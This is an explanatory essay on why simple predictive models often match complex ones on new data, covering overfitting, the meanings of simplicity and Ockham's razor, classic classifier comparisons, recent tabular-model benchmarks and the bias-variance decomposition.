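# Why simple methods often match or beat sophisticated ones on new data, and what Ockham's razor has to do with it

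## Training error, error on new cases, and the meanings of "simple"

A predictive model takes facts about a case and guesses something not yet known, such as whether a patient will recover. It can be as simple as one if-then rule or as elaborate as a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. Researchers have repeatedly found that simple models predict new cases nearly as well as elaborate ones, and sometimes better. Many people connect this finding with Ockham's razor, the old advice to prefer the simpler of two hypotheses. Whether the razor explains it depends on which errors one counts and on what "simpler" means.

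An imaginary lender has records of 1,000 past loans. For each borrower, the records include four facts from the time of application: income, existing debt, years in the current job, and payments missed in the previous two years. Of these borrowers, 800 repaid and 200 defaulted. The lender wants a model that predicts whether the next applicant will repay or default.

### Errors on old loans and on new ones

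The most basic model ignores all four facts and always guesses the more common outcome. It predicts "repay" for everybody and gets the 200 defaulters wrong, so its error is 20%. A model that uses the facts has to beat this baseline, which means 80% accuracy is no achievement here.

A rule that uses one fact could predict default for anyone who missed two or more payments. Suppose 150 borrowers fit that description and 100 of them defaulted. The rule is wrong about the 50 who repaid and about the 100 defaulters who missed fewer than two payments, which makes 150 mistakes in 1,000, or 15%. This is the rule's training error, its error on the data the lender fitted it to.

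The lender cares about people who have not applied yet. Out-of-sample error is a model's error on cases that played no part in fitting or choosing it. It estimates the probability that the model misclassifies a new case drawn at random, a quantity the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2023) defines in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*. If the lender had settled on the missed-payments rule before opening the records, 15% would be a fair estimate of that probability, and more records would improve the estimate. If the lender tried many rules and kept this one because it fitted best, 15% is probably too low, since part of the fit is luck.

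Flexible methods can push this to an extreme. A program could store the files of the 200 defaulters and predict default only for an applicant whose four facts match one of those files exactly. Its training error would be zero, provided no borrower who repaid had an identical file. But new applicants would almost never match an old file to the pound of income, so the program would predict "repay" for nearly everyone, and its out-of-sample error would be about 20%, the same as the baseline. Domingos (2012), in *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning*, uses a classifier of this kind to show that severe overfitting can occur even without mislabelled cases.

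Overfitting means fitting accidents of the training data, so that out-of-sample error rises while training error falls. It can make a model less accurate than the baseline. Suppose the four facts had no bearing on default, and a program copied the outcome of whichever past borrower most resembled the applicant. It would predict default for a random fifth of applicants, so its error on new loans would be 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, or 32%, against 20% for always guessing "repay". Its error on the old loans would again be zero.

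Some error remains whatever rule the lender uses. If 30% of applicants with a given set of facts default, the best prediction for all of them is "repay", which is wrong for that 30%. In general, if a share *p* of applicants with the same facts default, the best prediction has an error rate equal to the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. The average of that rate over all applicants is the irreducible error. It is irreducible only for the given inputs. Suppose the lender had recorded only whether a borrower missed two payments, and the proportions in the records hold for future applicants. Then the irreducible error is 15%, which the one-fact rule already achieves, and no neural network could do better with the same input. Recording another fact, such as whether the applicant's employer is about to close, might reduce the error.

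### Checking a model, and holding it back

The lender can estimate out-of-sample error by fitting the model on 700 loans and counting its mistakes on 300 others. This estimate is rough. A model whose real error is 15% will make about 45 mistakes on 300 loans, but chance will commonly shift that count by six in either direction, so the measured error could easily be 13% or 17%. The estimate also becomes unreliable if the held-back loans help to choose the model, which Domingos warns can happen when the builder uses them to adjust settings and does a lot of adjusting.

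Cross-validation wastes less data than setting aside a single test set. The lender divides the 1,000 loans at random into ten groups of 100, fits the model on nine groups, counts its mistakes on the tenth, and repeats this until each group has been the test set once. The average of the ten error rates estimates the method's error rate on new loans. A lender who uses cross-validation to choose among too many settings will also start to overfit the cross-validation results.

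Its most common job is to set the strength of regularisation, which is any device that stops a method from fitting the training data as closely as it could. Suppose the lender uses decision trees, which are branching sequences of yes-or-no questions about the applicant. The best tree with one question has a training error of 15%, the best with 12 questions has 9%, and one with 200 questions has none. The lender could charge each tree a penalty for its size and pick the tree with the lowest total:

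total = training error + λ × number of questions

With λ at 0.01 percentage points per question, the totals for the trees with 1, 12 and 200 questions are 15.01, 9.12 and 2, so the 200-question tree has the lowest total. With λ at 0.5 they are 15.5, 15 and 100, and the 12-question tree has the lowest. With λ at 1 the single question does. The training error doesn't show which λ is right, so the lender tries several and keeps the one with the lowest cross-validated error. Other forms of regularisation penalise large weights in a formula instead of the number of parts.

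All of these checks assume that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Statistical learning theory, the standard mathematical account of learning from examples, assumes that a single unknown probability distribution produces both the training cases and the new ones, each independently of the others. For the lender, this means that the mix of applicants stays the same, and so does the relation between their four facts and their chance of default. A recession or an advertising campaign aimed at students would break the assumption. The locked-away loans can't reveal either change, because they come from the same past data as the rest. Sterkenburg (2026), in a sequel also titled *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, notes that theorists disagree about how realistic the assumption is, and that a shift between the training data and the domain of use threatens the definition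 of a model's error on new cases.

### Four things "simple" can mean

The missed-payments rule looks simpler than a 200-question tree by any definition. Many other comparisons are harder to judge, because people use "simple" for at least four properties: few components, little flexibility, a short description, and little need for tuning.

In the review *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two kinds of parsimony that people most often confuse. Parsimony by components favors the model with fewer meaningful parts, such as causes, mechanisms or variables. Parsimony by constraints favors the less flexible model, the one that could fit fewer distinct patterns of data. In their example of an untested drug, the hypothesis that the drug has no effect is parsimonious by constraints because only one kind of result fits it, whereas the hypothesis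 that it has some effect, of any size and in either direction, fits almost any result.

Flexibility is easy to count if the lender reduces each of the four facts to a yes or a no. There are 16 kinds of applicant, and a prediction rule assigns "repay" or "default" to each kind, which gives 2¹⁶ or 65,536 possible rules. A lender who allows only rules that use at most one fact has ten to choose from, which are two for each fact plus "always repay" and "always default". Each of these collections is a model class, the set of models a learning method chooses from. The capacity of a class measures how many different patterns of data it can fit. The larger class can fit all 65,536 patterns of outcomes across the 16 kinds of applicant, and the smaller class can fit only ten.

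Sterkenburg stresses that capacity is a property of a class of models, not of any single model in it. A fitted model makes one fixed prediction for each applicant, so it has no flexibility. Someone who calls one fitted model simpler than another must therefore mean something other than flexibility, or be comparing the classes the two models came from.

A method with more components is often less constrained too. If the lender adds a fifth fact to a weighted formula, the formula gains both a component and a new weight that the lender can adjust to fit the records. The two measures of simplicity can disagree when the components leave nothing to adjust. Dubova and colleagues give the example of quantum electrodynamics, the physical theory of light and electrically charged matter, which is complex by components but parsimonious by constraints. It contains many theoretical components, yet its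 predictions are so precise that very few experimental results would be compatible with it.

A formula can also have a single adjustable number and unlimited flexibility. Domingos and Sterkenburg both cite the sine curve. Let *x* be an applicant's debt as a fraction of income, and predict default whenever sin(*ax*) is positive, where the lender can choose any number *a*. Suppose three past borrowers owed 10%, 1% and 0.1% of their income, and that they defaulted, repaid and defaulted in that order. If *a* is 101π, the three values of *ax* are 10.1π, 1.01π and 0.101π. The sine is positive for the first, negative for the second and positive for the third, so the formula fits all three borrowers. Another value of *a* would fit any other set of outcomes equally well, and the same method works for any number of borrowers whose values of *x* shrink by a factor of ten at each step. This class of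 formulas has infinite capacity, even though it is about as simple as a class can be when measured by its number of parameters.

A third tradition measures simplicity by length. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* (Grünwald, 2004) presents a method that, of two models that fit equally well, prefers the one that permits a shorter description of the data. But length depends on the language. Suppose a credit bureau combines forty facts into one score. "Default if the score is under 600" is a short rule for a lender whose language has a term for the score, but a lender without that term needs a forty-term formula to state it. Sterkenburg points out that for any hypothesis that is simple in one language, somebody can design another language in which it is complex. Capacity avoids this problem because it depends on which patterns a class of models can fit, not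 on how anyone writes the models down.

Practitioners often call a method simple when it works without much adjustment. Domingos advises trying the simplest learners first, partly because sophisticated ones have more "knobs" to turn before they give good results. A method that needs little tuning can still be very flexible. The program that copies the most similar past borrower needs almost no tuning, yet it can reproduce nearly any set of records and has to store all of them. Tuning can also lead to overfitting, because every setting the lender tries is another chance to match accidents in the data. A method that tries a few models from a large class is less likely to overfit than one that tries a great many from a smaller class, so the size of the class is only a rough guide to the risk of overfitting.

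### Ockham's wording and Domingos's two razors

William of Ockham, an English Franciscan philosopher and theologian of the early fourteenth century, had none of this in mind. He wrote that "plurality should not be posited without necessity", as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science quotes him. Medieval writers had already inherited from Aristotle the principle that nature does nothing in vain. The famous Latin formula, *entia non sunt multiplicanda praeter necessitatem* (entities are not to be multiplied beyond necessity), comes from the Irish Franciscan John Punch, who put it in that form in 1639. The Ockham scholar Paul Vincent Spade, quoted in TheCollector's *What Is Ockham's Razor?*, says that the sentiment is Ockham's but that the formula appears nowhere in his texts. The closest passage Spade offers requires a reason for positing anything, except what is self-evident, known by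 experience or proved by Scripture.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity*, the modern razor is only very loosely connected to the medieval one. Philosophers now treat it as a rule for choosing between theories, and they distinguish theories that posit few kinds of thing from theories with few and concise principles. These two kinds of simplicity can conflict. Astronomers accounted for irregularities in the orbits of other planets by positing Neptune, which nobody could then observe directly, rather than complicating the laws of celestial mechanics. The razor can also be a rule about belief, that the simpler theory is more reasonable to believe, or a rule about method, that it is more sensible to work with.

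For predictive models the most useful division comes from a 1999 article by Domingos, which Sterkenburg quotes. Both of its razors concern a tie between two models:

- The first razor: given two models with the same out-of-sample error, prefer the simpler one, because "simplicity is desirable in itself".
- The second razor: given two models with the same training error, prefer the simpler one, because "it is likely to have lower generalization error", that is, lower out-of-sample error.

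The first razor is hard to dispute. If two models will predict equally well for next year's applicants, a loan officer may as well use the one that fits on a card. The second razor, the one examined here, is a factual claim about prediction, and Domingos rejects it as a general principle.

The second razor covers only models that fit the training data equally well. The one-fact rule has a training error of 15% and a 12-question tree has 9%, so the rule doing as well as the tree on new applicants does not confirm the razor. Giving up some fit to get a simpler model, as regularisation does, is a different policy and needs its own justification.

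Applying the second razor also leads to different choices under different senses of "simple". The three borrowers from earlier owed 10%, 1% and 0.1% of their income. The sine formula fits them with one number. So does a two-number rule that predicts "repay" if debt is between 0.5% and 5% of income and "default" otherwise. Both have a training error of zero. Someone who counts adjustable numbers should expect the sine formula to predict better, although it predicts "repay" for an applicant who owes 11% of income and "default" for one who owes 12%. Someone who goes by capacity should choose the two-number rule, because it comes from a class that could not have fitted the three borrowers if each outcome had been reversed.

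## Simple and complex classifiers on benchmark data

The lender's missed-payments rule sorts borrowers by a single attribute, or recorded fact about each case. Robert Holte called such rules 1-rules in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets* (1993) and measured how much accuracy a researcher gives up by using one. He wrote a program named 1R that learns a 1-rule from examples, and compared it with C4, one of the leading decision-tree programs of the time, on datasets that other researchers were already using to test much more elaborate methods.

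### How 1R builds a rule

1R makes one candidate rule for each attribute and keeps the most accurate. On the lender's 1,000 loans it would take these steps:

1. For each value of an attribute, count the borrowers who repaid and the borrowers who defaulted. Suppose the file records missed payments as "none", "one" or "two or more". Of the 600 borrowers with none, 50 defaulted. So did 50 of the 250 with one, and 100 of the 150 with two or more.
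2. For each value, predict the more common outcome. That gives "repay" for none or one and "default" for two or more. A blank entry counts as a value of its own.
3. Add up the mistakes. Each of the three groups contributes 50, which gives the 15% training error found earlier.
4. Do the same for income, debt and years in the job, then keep the attribute whose rule makes the fewest mistakes. If two rules tie, pick one at random.

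Income needs some preparation, because almost every borrower has a different one. A separate prediction for each exact income would overfit. So the program lines the borrowers up by income and cuts the line into intervals. An interval has to contain more than six borrowers with the same outcome, and it ends only where the next borrower's outcome differs from the interval's majority. If seven of the nine lowest earners defaulted, including the ninth, and the tenth repaid, the first interval stops after the ninth borrower and the rule predicts default for anyone in it. Only the top interval may hold fewer. (For his two smallest datasets Holte lowered the minimum from six to three.)

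This minimum is a crude form of regularisation. It doesn't protect against an attribute such as a patient's name, which gives a perfect 1-rule on the training data but doesn't help classify new patients. Two of Holte's datasets had an attribute like that, and he deleted those attributes by hand.

### 1R against C4

Holte used 16 datasets of 47 to 8,124 cases, including medical records, votes in the US Congress and chess positions. For each dataset, he trained both programs on a random two-thirds of the cases, measured their accuracy on the remaining third, and averaged the results over 25 such splits.

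C4 was more accurate than 1R on all 16 datasets, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. Two datasets, on chess endgames and soybean diseases, account for much of that gap, which averaged 3.1 points on the other 14. On the congressional data, where the task is to predict each member's party, 1R reached 95.2% using a single vote, and C4's tree reached 95.6%. Holte also tested a copy of this dataset without its most informative vote. 1R's accuracy fell 8.4 points to 86.8% and C4's fell 6.2 points to 89.4%, so the tree also depended heavily on that one vote.

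Some of the close results mean little because neither program learned much. In the breast cancer data, always guessing the more common outcome is right 70.3% of the time. C4 was right 72.0% of the time and 1R 68.7%, which is worse than the baseline. C4's trees were also simpler in use than they looked. Their longest branch had 6.6 questions on average, but a typical case was classified after 2.3, so Holte was largely comparing one question with about two.

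On the chess dataset, however, 1R was much less accurate than C4. The task is to say whether each of 3,196 endgame positions is won. Always guessing the more common answer gives 52.2% accuracy, while 1R reached 67.6% and C4 reached 99.2%. A chess expert had designed the 36 attributes for ID3, another decision-tree program. Of these, 35 take two values and the other takes three, so any attribute 1R chooses divides the positions into only two or three groups. 1R must give every position in a group the same answer, but whether a position is won depends on several features together, so each group contains many positions of both kinds.

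Suppose White wins when exactly one of two features is present, and all four combinations are equally common. Knowing either feature alone leaves White's chance of winning at one half, so every 1-rule is right half the time. A tree that tests both features is always right.

To check whether 1R had merely picked the wrong chess attribute, Holte scored all its candidate rules on the test positions and took the best. Accuracy rose only to 69.2%. C4's tree applied about 4.5 tests per position, and sometimes as many as 13. On the other datasets, the best 1-rule chosen this way was on average only 0.28 points behind C4. This overstates how well 1R can do in practice, since nobody can choose a rule by its results on future cases, but it suggests that most of the shortfall outside chess came from picking the wrong attribute.

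The soybean data posed another obstacle for 1R, clearest in a larger dataset with 15 diseases. No attribute there takes more than ten values, so a 1-rule can name at most ten of the diseases, and Holte calculated that even the best possible one would be only 86% accurate. He did not think the shortage of values was the whole explanation, because the attributes in the congressional data also have few values and 1R did well on them. 1R's accuracy also depends on whether any single attribute happens to match the classes closely.

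A second level of questions recovers a good deal of what 1R misses. Holte's *Elaboration on Two Points* (2006) compared the accuracy of trees with zero, one and two levels of questions on 15 datasets. On average, the first level added 16.6 percentage points and the second added 5.4. The second level added more than the first on four datasets, including chess, where it raised accuracy from 66.1% to 86.9%. On four datasets it lowered accuracy. Returns therefore tend to diminish, but not on every dataset. Two-level trees beat the full trees of C4.5, the successor to C4, on four of the 15 datasets.

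Holte's original article cast some doubt on whether research into bigger trees was worthwhile. Elomaa (1994), in *In Defense of C4.5*, replied that the difference in accuracy was small in absolute terms but still significant, and questioned how representative the datasets were. Elomaa also found some significant differences between the best possible one-level and multilevel trees.

Holte's results give that reply some support if one compares error rates instead of accuracies. On the 14 datasets other than chess and soybeans, 1R's average error was 19.0% and C4's was 15.8%, so 1R made about a fifth more mistakes. On the hypothyroid data, the accuracies were close, at 97.2% for 1R and 99.1% for C4, but a clinic using 1R's rule would misdiagnose about three times as many patients as one using C4 (2.8% against 0.9%).

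### Hand's table and Friedman's objection

The question of how to count came up again when Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, argued that decades of new classification methods had brought much less practical benefit than their inventors believed. The statistician David Hand took perhaps the oldest formal method, linear discriminant analysis, which Ronald Fisher devised. For two classes, it multiplies each attribute by a weight, adds up the results and predicts one class if the total is above a cut-off and the other if it is below. Hand picked ten datasets at random and searched the literature for the lowest error that any method had achieved on each. He then worked out how much of the achievable improvement the linear method had captured:

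share = (baseline error − linear error) ÷ (baseline error − best error)

As with the loans, the baseline always guesses the most common class. On data about diabetes among the Pima people, its error is 35.0%, compared with 22.1% for the linear method and 19.8% for the best method. The linear method therefore achieved 12.9 of the best method's 15.2 percentage points of improvement over the baseline, or 85%, its lowest share on any of the ten datasets. On most of them its share was over 90%, and on two it equalled the best method. The table below covers six of the datasets. Its first five columns come from Hand, and the last is the linear method's error divided by the best method's.

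| Dataset | Baseline error | Linear error | Best error | Share of gain | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image segmentation | 76.0% | 8.3% | 1.4% | 91% | 5.9 |
| Satellite images | 75.8% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 89% | 1.9 |
| Congressional votes | 38.6% | 4.6% | 2.7% | 95% | 1.7 |
| Vehicle outlines | 75.0% | 21.6% | 14.5% | 88% | 1.5 |
| Pima diabetes | 35.0% | 22.1% | 19.8% | 85% | 1.1 |
| Heart disease | 56.0% | 14.1% | 14.1% | 100% | 1.0 |

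Hand first pointed out that each improvement leaves less error to remove. The lender's baseline error is 20%, and the missed-payments rule cuts it to 15%. If the irreducible error with all four facts is 12%, even the best method can remove only three more points, fewer than the five removed by the first fact. Hand added that a linear boundary often does well on real data because the classes usually have different averages, and that patterns no line could separate, such as intertwined spirals, are very rare outside artificial examples. He also argued that equal weights often do nearly as well as the best ones.

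In *Comment* (2006), Jerome Friedman, a statistician who helped develop boosted trees, read the same table and reached the opposite conclusion. The linear method's error was at least 45% higher than the best method's in more than half of the examples, and nearly six times as high in one. Hand had noticed the sixfold ratio but thought it mattered little, because when both errors are small the difference affects only a small proportion of new cases. Friedman called this "true but not relevant". If a program that reads zip codes makes twice as many errors, the post office pays twice as much to deal with misdirected mail. Friedman had never seen a problem in which costs were proportional to Hand's share.

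I think Friedman is right about the share. It depends heavily on how often guessing is wrong, which is very often when there are many classes. On the segmentation data, guessing is wrong 76% of the time, so a method can make six times as many mistakes as the best one and still achieve 91% of its improvement over guessing. The ratio of error rates can also mislead, because 0.2% is double 0.1% even though the difference is only one mistake per 1,000 cases. Someone deciding whether to switch methods needs the difference in error rates, which is 6.9 mistakes per 100 images for the segmentation data and 2.3 per 100 people for the Pima data. They then have to weigh the harm from those mistakes against the expense of the better method.

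Another problem with the table is that, for each dataset, Hand compared the linear method with the lowest error in a large literature. The lowest of many error estimates is probably lower than the error the winning method would have on new cases. Friedman acknowledged that this bias, of unknown size, makes the linear method look worse than it should, but he still found it hard to conclude that the method was competitive with the best.

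Friedman's more fundamental objection was to using error rates at all. A method can achieve the lowest possible error rate by identifying the most likely outcome in each case, even if its probabilities are badly off. Suppose one borrower has a 5% chance of default, another has a 45% chance, and a crude formula gives both of them 25%. The formula predicts "repay" for both, as a perfect model would, so it has the same error rate as the perfect model. But a lender who sets interest rates by risk, or who can fund only the safest half of applicants, would much prefer the perfect model. Friedman expected flexible methods to be distinctly better than simple ones at ranking cases or estimating probabilities, even when their error rates were close. He also noted that nearly all the comparisons in Hand's article used error rate, though Hand had criticised other researchers for relying on it.

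In *Rejoinder*, Hand agreed that there had been substantial advances and that a ratio of error rates might be sensible for zip codes, but he imagined that the distribution of handwritten zip codes was fairly static. His doubts concerned problems where the distribution changes, such as lending, in which a small advantage measured on old data may disappear before anyone can use it.

### Boosted trees, neural networks and pretrained models

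Friedman had named boosting among the major advances, and boosted trees became the standard choice for tabular data, built with programs such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. A boosted model adds up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it. Deep neural networks took over image and language processing but for years failed to displace boosted trees on tabular data. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?* (Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches, and McElfresh and colleagues ran a larger comparison in 2023.

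Later work reached a different result, partly because it used better comparisons. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier studies and kept 51. The rest were duplicates, were too small, had quality problems or did not represent a real prediction task on tabular data. Only 12 of the 47 datasets in the 2022 comparison and 13 of the 196 in the 2023 one met these criteria. TabArena also combines several tuned versions of the same model, which neither earlier comparison did. For most methods it trains up to 201 versions with different settings, then scores the default version, the best tuned version and a weighted combination. With tuning and combining, the best neural networks equalled or beat boosted trees.

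TabArena also uses the kind of measure Friedman wanted. For tasks with two outcomes, it scores how well a model ranks cases. With loans, for example, the score is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Erickson and colleagues convert the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. A method with a 400-point lead should win ten comparisons for every one it loses. The scale is set so that a random forest (an average of many decision trees) with default settings has 1,000 points.

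The biggest change came from pretrained models. TabPFN is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. Hollmann and colleagues described its second version in *Nature* in 2025. According to Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, a web page that tracks results, the network was trained on about 100 million synthetic datasets. A user gives it the training rows together with the new rows, and it returns predictions in a single pass, without adjusting its weights to the user's data. On datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, it took 2.8 seconds to beat combinations of other models that had been tuned for four hours.

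TabPFN is an odd case under the senses of "simple" set out earlier. It has millions of parameters, so it is not simple by components, but it needs no tuning and may be the easiest method on the list for a practitioner to use.

In September 2026 Prior Labs released a new version of its model. The results below come from a TabArena leaderboard in the report on that version, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). The avoidable error, which TabArena calls improvability, is the average proportion of a method's error that a user would remove by switching to the best method on each dataset.

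| Method | Elo, all 51 datasets | Avoidable error, all 51 | Avoidable error, 36 datasets with 500–10,000 training rows | Avoidable error, 15 datasets with 10,000–100,000 training rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 (pretrained) | 1866 | 7.0% | 9.0% | 2.1% |
| TabICLv2 (pretrained) | 1565 | 11.8% | 13.0% | 8.9% |
| RealMLP (neural network, tuned and combined) | 1474 | 14.3% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
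| LightGBM (boosted trees, tuned and combined) | 1404 | 16.4% | 18.1% | 12.4% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees, tuned and combined) | 1394 | 16.1% | 18.2% | 10.9% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees, default settings) | 1203 | 20.1% | 22.3% | 14.8% |

TabPFN-3.5 leads LightGBM by 462 Elo points, which implies that it wins about 14 comparisons for each one it loses. Its wins are typically modest, since the two averages for avoidable error suggest that its error is roughly a tenth below LightGBM's. Preparing it takes about two seconds per 1,000 training rows, compared with seven minutes for tuned LightGBM. The advantage holds on both small and large tables, with a gap in avoidable error of about nine points on the 36 smaller datasets and about ten on the 15 larger ones.

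Prior Labs was measuring its own product, and three of the four people who maintained TabArena as of June 2026 are on its list of contributors. Rival pretrained models nevertheless rank just below TabPFN-3.5. One of them, TabFM+, which is based on a Google model, has a lower avoidable error than TabPFN-3.5 (5.8% against 7.0%) but a lower Elo rating. Prior Labs traced most of the difference in avoidable error to two datasets, on contaminants in hazelnut spread and on bankruptcies among Polish companies. Both models rank the cases in these datasets almost perfectly, so a tiny difference between the models is a large proportion of the remaining error. Hand had made the same argument against error ratios twenty years earlier.

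Linear models rank near the bottom of the TabArena leaderboard, according to a copy that Codesota took in June 2026. Tuned and combined linear models have an Elo rating of 962, slightly below the untuned random forest. LightGBM has 1433 and TabPFN-3, the predecessor of TabPFN-3.5, has 1673. These gaps imply odds of about 15 to 1 and 60 to 1 against the linear models. The explainable boosting machine has 1272. It replaces the single weight on each attribute with a curve and still adds up the results, so a person can follow how it reached any prediction. Using curves instead of single weights closes about two-thirds of the gap between linear models and LightGBM.

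These odds contradict Hand's table less than they seem to, because an Elo rating measures how often a method loses, not by how much. Under TabArena's scoring, the linear method in Hand's table would lose on eight datasets and tie on two, even though it captured at least 85% of the gain on every one. Still, we clearly can no longer expect a plain linear model to often beat a well-tuned modern method on ordinary tabular data.

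A simple method can still beat a particular sophisticated one. In *Tabular Models Benchmark*, Kalelioğlu tested 13 models in October 2026 for the consultancy AIMultiple, on 19 datasets with between 435 and 48,800 rows. Logistic regression, a linear method that outputs probabilities, scored 554 on the benchmark's own Elo scale, compared with 527 for XGBoost and 673 for LightGBM. Two pretrained models scored much higher, TabPFN-3.5 with 1363 and LimiX-2 with 1503, the top score. Nineteen datasets are too few to show whether logistic regression or XGBoost is better, but the gap between them and the pretrained models is too large to be explained by the choice of datasets.

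Pretrained models have had more trouble with very large tables and with cases that differ systematically from the training data. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) compares models on 142 datasets with between 100 and a million training rows. Some require predictions for a group absent from the training data, such as a new hospital or country, and others for a later period. Pretrained models were significantly better than all the others on half of the datasets, and at least one of them matched the best conventional method on another 20%. They clearly lost on 42 datasets. Of the dataset properties examined, only two had a statistically significant association with poor results for pretrained models: more than 100,000 training rows, and groups missing from the training data. On such data, tuned trees and tuned neural networks were still ahead.

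TabPFN-3.5 has narrowed this gap but not closed it. In Prior Labs' results on the same benchmark, it ranks first overall, but tuned and combined neural networks still do better on large tables, new groups and later periods. When tables with more than 100,000 rows are excluded, it matches the best conventional methods on new groups and later periods. However, for some of the group datasets, Prior Labs gave its models a column identifying each row's group, which the benchmark's standard procedure removes.

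## Variance: the error that comes from estimating a model

If the lender had collected a different 1,000 loans, the same method would have produced a different model. Part of a model's error on new cases comes from this dependence on the sample, and that part is usually larger for flexible methods than for rigid ones. When the prediction is a number and we measure error by its square, a little algebra separates this part from the rest.

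### The three parts of squared error

Suppose the lender wants to predict the profit on a loan instead of whether the borrower will repay. Consider only applicants who share one particular set of facts, and define four quantities:

- *y* is the profit on a new loan to one of these applicants.
- *f* is the average profit on all such loans, which is the best prediction anyone could make from these facts.
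- *g* is the prediction the lender's method gives after fitting one training sample.
- *m* is the average of *g* over all the training samples of that size that the lender might have drawn.

The error on the new loan is *y* − *g*. Adding and subtracting *f* and *m* leaves it unchanged:

y − g = (y − f) + (f − m) + (m − g)

Squaring the right-hand side gives three squares and three cross products, and each cross product averages zero:

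- In 2(*y* − *f*)(*f* − *m*), the factor *f* − *m* is a fixed number, and *y* − *f* averages zero because *f* is the average of *y*.
- In 2(*f* − *m*)(*m* − *g*), the factor *f* − *m* is fixed again, and *m* − *g* averages zero because *m* is the average of *g*.
- In 2(*y* − *f*)(*m* − *g*), both factors vary. But the new loan played no part in the training sample, so the factors are independent, and the average of their product is the product of their averages, which is zero.

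Only the squares remain:

average of (y − g)² = average of (y − f)² + (f − m)² + average of (m − g)²

The terms on the right are the irreducible error, the squared bias and the variance. Averaging their sum over all kinds of applicant gives the method's out-of-sample error.

Suppose these loans earn £500 on average, with a standard deviation of £300. The lender's method predicts £600 on average, and its predictions have a standard deviation of £200 from one training sample to the next. Working in hundreds of pounds, its expected squared error is 9 (noise) + 1 (squared bias) + 4 (variance) = 14. A cruder method might be £150 off on average but have a standard deviation of only £50. Its expected squared error is 9 + 2.25 + 0.25 = 11.5, so it predicts better despite its larger bias.

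The algebra also explains why training error is too low. If a loan in the training sample earned more than *f*, the method raised its prediction for such loans. So *y* − *f* and *m* − *g* tend to have opposite signs on training cases, and their product lowers the measured error.

The error of yes-or-no predictions doesn't split so neatly into bias and variance. If a model predicts default whenever the estimated chance is above 50%, moving the estimate from 60% to 90% doesn't change the prediction, but moving it from 49% to 51% does.

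### Ten coefficients against two

Suppose the outcome is a weighted sum of *p* predictors plus random noise with a variance of 1. The predictors are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. The modeller has *n* cases and estimates the weights, or coefficients, by least squares, which means choosing the ones with the smallest squared training error. The expected out-of-sample error is then

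1 + p/(n − p − 1)

The 1 is the irreducible error. Least squares gets each coefficient right on average, so there is no bias, but each estimate has a variance of 1/(*n* − *p* − 1). On a new case, the prediction multiplies the mistake in each coefficient by that predictor's value, whose square averages 1. So each of the *p* coefficients adds 1/(*n* − *p* − 1) to the error.

With 30 cases, the expected error is 1.07 for two coefficients, 1.53 for ten, 3.22 for twenty and 29 for twenty-eight. The formula stops applying when there are nearly as many coefficients as cases. With many more coefficients than cases, the error can fall again, a pattern called double descent.

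Now suppose that ten predictors really do affect the outcome, and compare the full formula with one that uses only two of them. Let *s* be the signal variance of the eight dropped predictors, which is the amount of variation in the outcome that they account for. It equals the sum of their squared coefficients. For the two-predictor formula this variation is just extra noise, so its expected error is (1 + *s*)(1 + 2/(*n* − 3)). It beats the full formula when

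(1 + s)(n − 1)/(n − 3) < (n − 1)/(n − 11)

which simplifies to *s* < 8/(*n* − 11). With 30 cases the limit is 8/19, or about 0.42. With 300 cases it is 8/289, or about 0.028.

The table shows what happens if each dropped predictor has a true coefficient of 0.2, so that *s* is 8 × 0.04 = 0.32.

| Cases | Predictors used | Training error | Squared bias | Variance | Out-of-sample error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
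| 30 | ten | 0.67 | 0 | 0.53 | 1.53 |
| 30 | two | 1.23 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 1.42 |
| 300 | ten | 0.97 | 0 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 300 | two | 1.31 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 1.33 |

With 30 cases, the true formula fits the training data much better than the simpler one but predicts new cases worse. Its estimate of each coefficient is typically off by about 0.23, which is more than the true value of 0.2, so setting the coefficient to zero gives a smaller error than estimating it. With 300 cases, the typical error falls to 0.06 and the true formula predicts much better. The two formulas predict equally well at 36 cases.

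So a modeller can be right to predict with a formula they know is false. But the example assumes that someone chose the two predictors in advance. A modeller who searches the 30 cases for the best two will pick different ones in different samples, which adds more variance.

A false restriction also adds error that more data never removes; in the table, the squared bias is 0.32 at both sample sizes. Dubova and colleagues mention an example in which simple models of brain activity show oscillations where the activity is only changing slowly.

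Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, ran a similar demonstration with curves. They invented a yearly temperature pattern that followed a cubic equation, drew samples of 30 noisy observations, and fitted polynomials of increasing degree. The quadratic predicted better than the polynomial of degree 10, even though only the degree-10 polynomial can match a cubic pattern exactly. With real temperatures from London in 2000, each extra degree lowered the training error, but the polynomial of degree 4 predicted best.

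### Take-the-best and the "bias bias"

Gigerenzer and Brighton study heuristics, which are quick rules of judgement that ignore part of the available information. One of them, take-the-best, decides which of two things ranks higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more people. It relies on yes-or-no facts, called cues, such as whether a city has an airport or a team in the top soccer league, and it has three steps:

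1. Go through the cues in order of validity, starting with the most valid.
2. Stop at the first cue on which the two cities differ.
3. Pick the city with the value that usually goes with a larger population, and ignore the remaining cues. If no cue separates the cities, guess.

A cue's validity is its share of correct answers among the pairs it separates. If a sample has 40 pairs in which only one city has an airport, and that city is the larger in 32 of them, the airport cue has a validity of 0.8.

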